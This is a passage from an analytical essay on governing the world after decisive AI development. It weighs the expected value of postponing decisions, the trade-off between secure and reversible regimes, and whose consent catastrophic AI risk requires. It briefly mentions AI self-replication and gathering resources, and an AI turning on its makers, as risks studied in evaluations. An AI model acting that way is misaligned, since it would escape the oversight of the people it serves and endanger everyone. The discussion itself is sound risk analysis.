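The winners could also follow Soares's advice and postpone decisions about the long-run future. They would have to rule out dividing up space, redesigning people's minds and signing treaties that AI enforces forever, as well as launching a sovereign AI, because any of these could settle the matter before anyone had properly discussed it.

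Suppose a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0.3, and people who decide today have a 50% chance of choosing well. Deciding today then has an expected value of 0.65. If fifty years of study raise the chance to 80%, deciding later has an expected value of 0.86, provided nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Waiting is better if the chance of losing everything during those fifty years is below 24%. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 5%, well below that threshold, but a risk of 1% a year adds up to 39%, which exceeds it.

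So the winners can postpone these decisions only after making the world quite safe. Whoever keeps it safe in the meantime may lock in their own values, as Hanson warns, or face pressure to choose early. Even a patient interim government has to run schools, settle disputes and decide what counts as a person, all of which shape what people will want in fifty years.

### Why security and reversibility conflict

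A regime strong enough to keep everyone safe may also be able to resist correction, and one that people can easily remove may not keep them safe. The running example shows roughly how good a method of correction has to be.

Let x be the chance that the method ends a bad regime, and y the chance that it ends a good one, by mistake or because an enemy exploits it. Suppose that in either case the world returns to the baseline, B. As before, p is the probability of an outcome and v its worth, with L for bad lock-in and S for the secure state. The method is worth having when

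p_L × (B − v_L) × x > p_S × (1 − B) × y

Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of reaching a secure state worth 1 and a 10% chance of locking in a bad regime worth 0.1, and undoing either returns the world to a baseline worth 0.6. Reversibility is then better than permanence only if the chance of undoing the bad regime, x, is more than four times the chance of undoing the secure state, y. If the bad regime is worth −1, x only needs to exceed 1.25 times y, so reversibility matters most to people who fear the worst regimes.

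Small yearly chances also add up. Suppose the method has a 10% chance each year of ending a bad regime and a 1% chance of ending a good one. In this example, the best plan is to keep the regime reversible for about ten years and then make it permanent. If it stays reversible for more than about 27 years, the method does more harm than good, because by then it has removed nearly all the bad regimes it ever will but still threatens the good ones. But if nobody can remove the regime after ten years, bad rulers have a strong reason to behave well until then.

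The most hopeful reply is that people can replace the rulers without ending the protection. Voters change governments all the time without abolishing the police. If wrongly removing a good regime puts other fairly decent people in charge, leaving the world at 0.9 instead of 0.6, x only has to be larger than y. The power to keep people safe can also be narrower than the power to rule them. An agency that can shut down large data centres but has no army would find it hard to run a tyranny. Its members could also make it easier to suspend the AI's instructions than to add to them. Four of the five states might have to approve a new order, while any two could freeze the instructions, so that the AI kept blocking dangerous projects but took on no other tasks.

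However, a cruel ruler would try to dismantle such a method immediately, while a decent one would respect it, so x could easily be lower than y. Somebody also has to be able to overpower the enforcers if they refuse to leave, and whoever can do that can take over the protection or end it. The agency's narrow powers may also grow, because, like inspectors enforcing a long ban, it would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

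The two sides disagree mainly about whether anything can constrain the people who control the strongest AI. If that AI reliably enforces the rules against its own operators, the conflict mostly goes away, since no human rival has to be strong enough to enforce them. But this works only if the AI is aligned and nobody has tampered with it, and METR's reviews suggest that evaluators can't yet establish this even for much weaker systems. The conflict is probably easier to reduce before the launch, while other countries can still refuse to cooperate and no leader knows who will end up in control.

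### Who has to agree?

None of these arrangements gives the rest of the world a say in whether to run the risk at all. Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to rise. The driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Nearly everyone would refuse. Advanced AI offers far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it also puts far more lives at risk, and the rest of the world, unlike the passenger, is not asked.

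People have put everyone's lives at risk without asking before. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946 and the test took place in July 1945, so the project's leaders couldn't have read that sentence beforehand, but the uncertainty was presumably no smaller then. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but it also called for more research, and OpenAI released the model without waiting for the results.

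Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb test could not have ignited the atmosphere. This doesn't show that the decision to go ahead was right, because the people who made it did not know that. The precedent is less frightening than AI in one way, because a physical calculation could settle whether the atmosphere would ignite, and nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AI will turn on its makers.

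Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns developers not to apply such a number to each release separately. If every launch carries a 2% risk, humanity will more likely than not be extinct after 35 launches, so anyone who accepts a risk should know whether it covers one attempt or a series.

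Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a democratic decision, with AI risk at the centre of election campaigns and voters who understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. A national election would still leave out most of the people at risk, and no vote can include future generations, who would have to live under whatever regime resulted.

Reversible arrangements reduce the problem but don't remove it. People can reasonably agree to an emergency government for ten years if they will be able to change their minds and dismiss it. They can't withdraw their agreement to a launch after it has killed them, so their consent to the risk of catastrophe has to come beforehand.

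Asking for consent also reveals the plan. A developer preparing to disable its rivals has the same reason for secrecy as the Manhattan Project did, since a public debate would warn them. A joint project or a treaty doesn't depend on surprise, so its supporters can put it to a vote.
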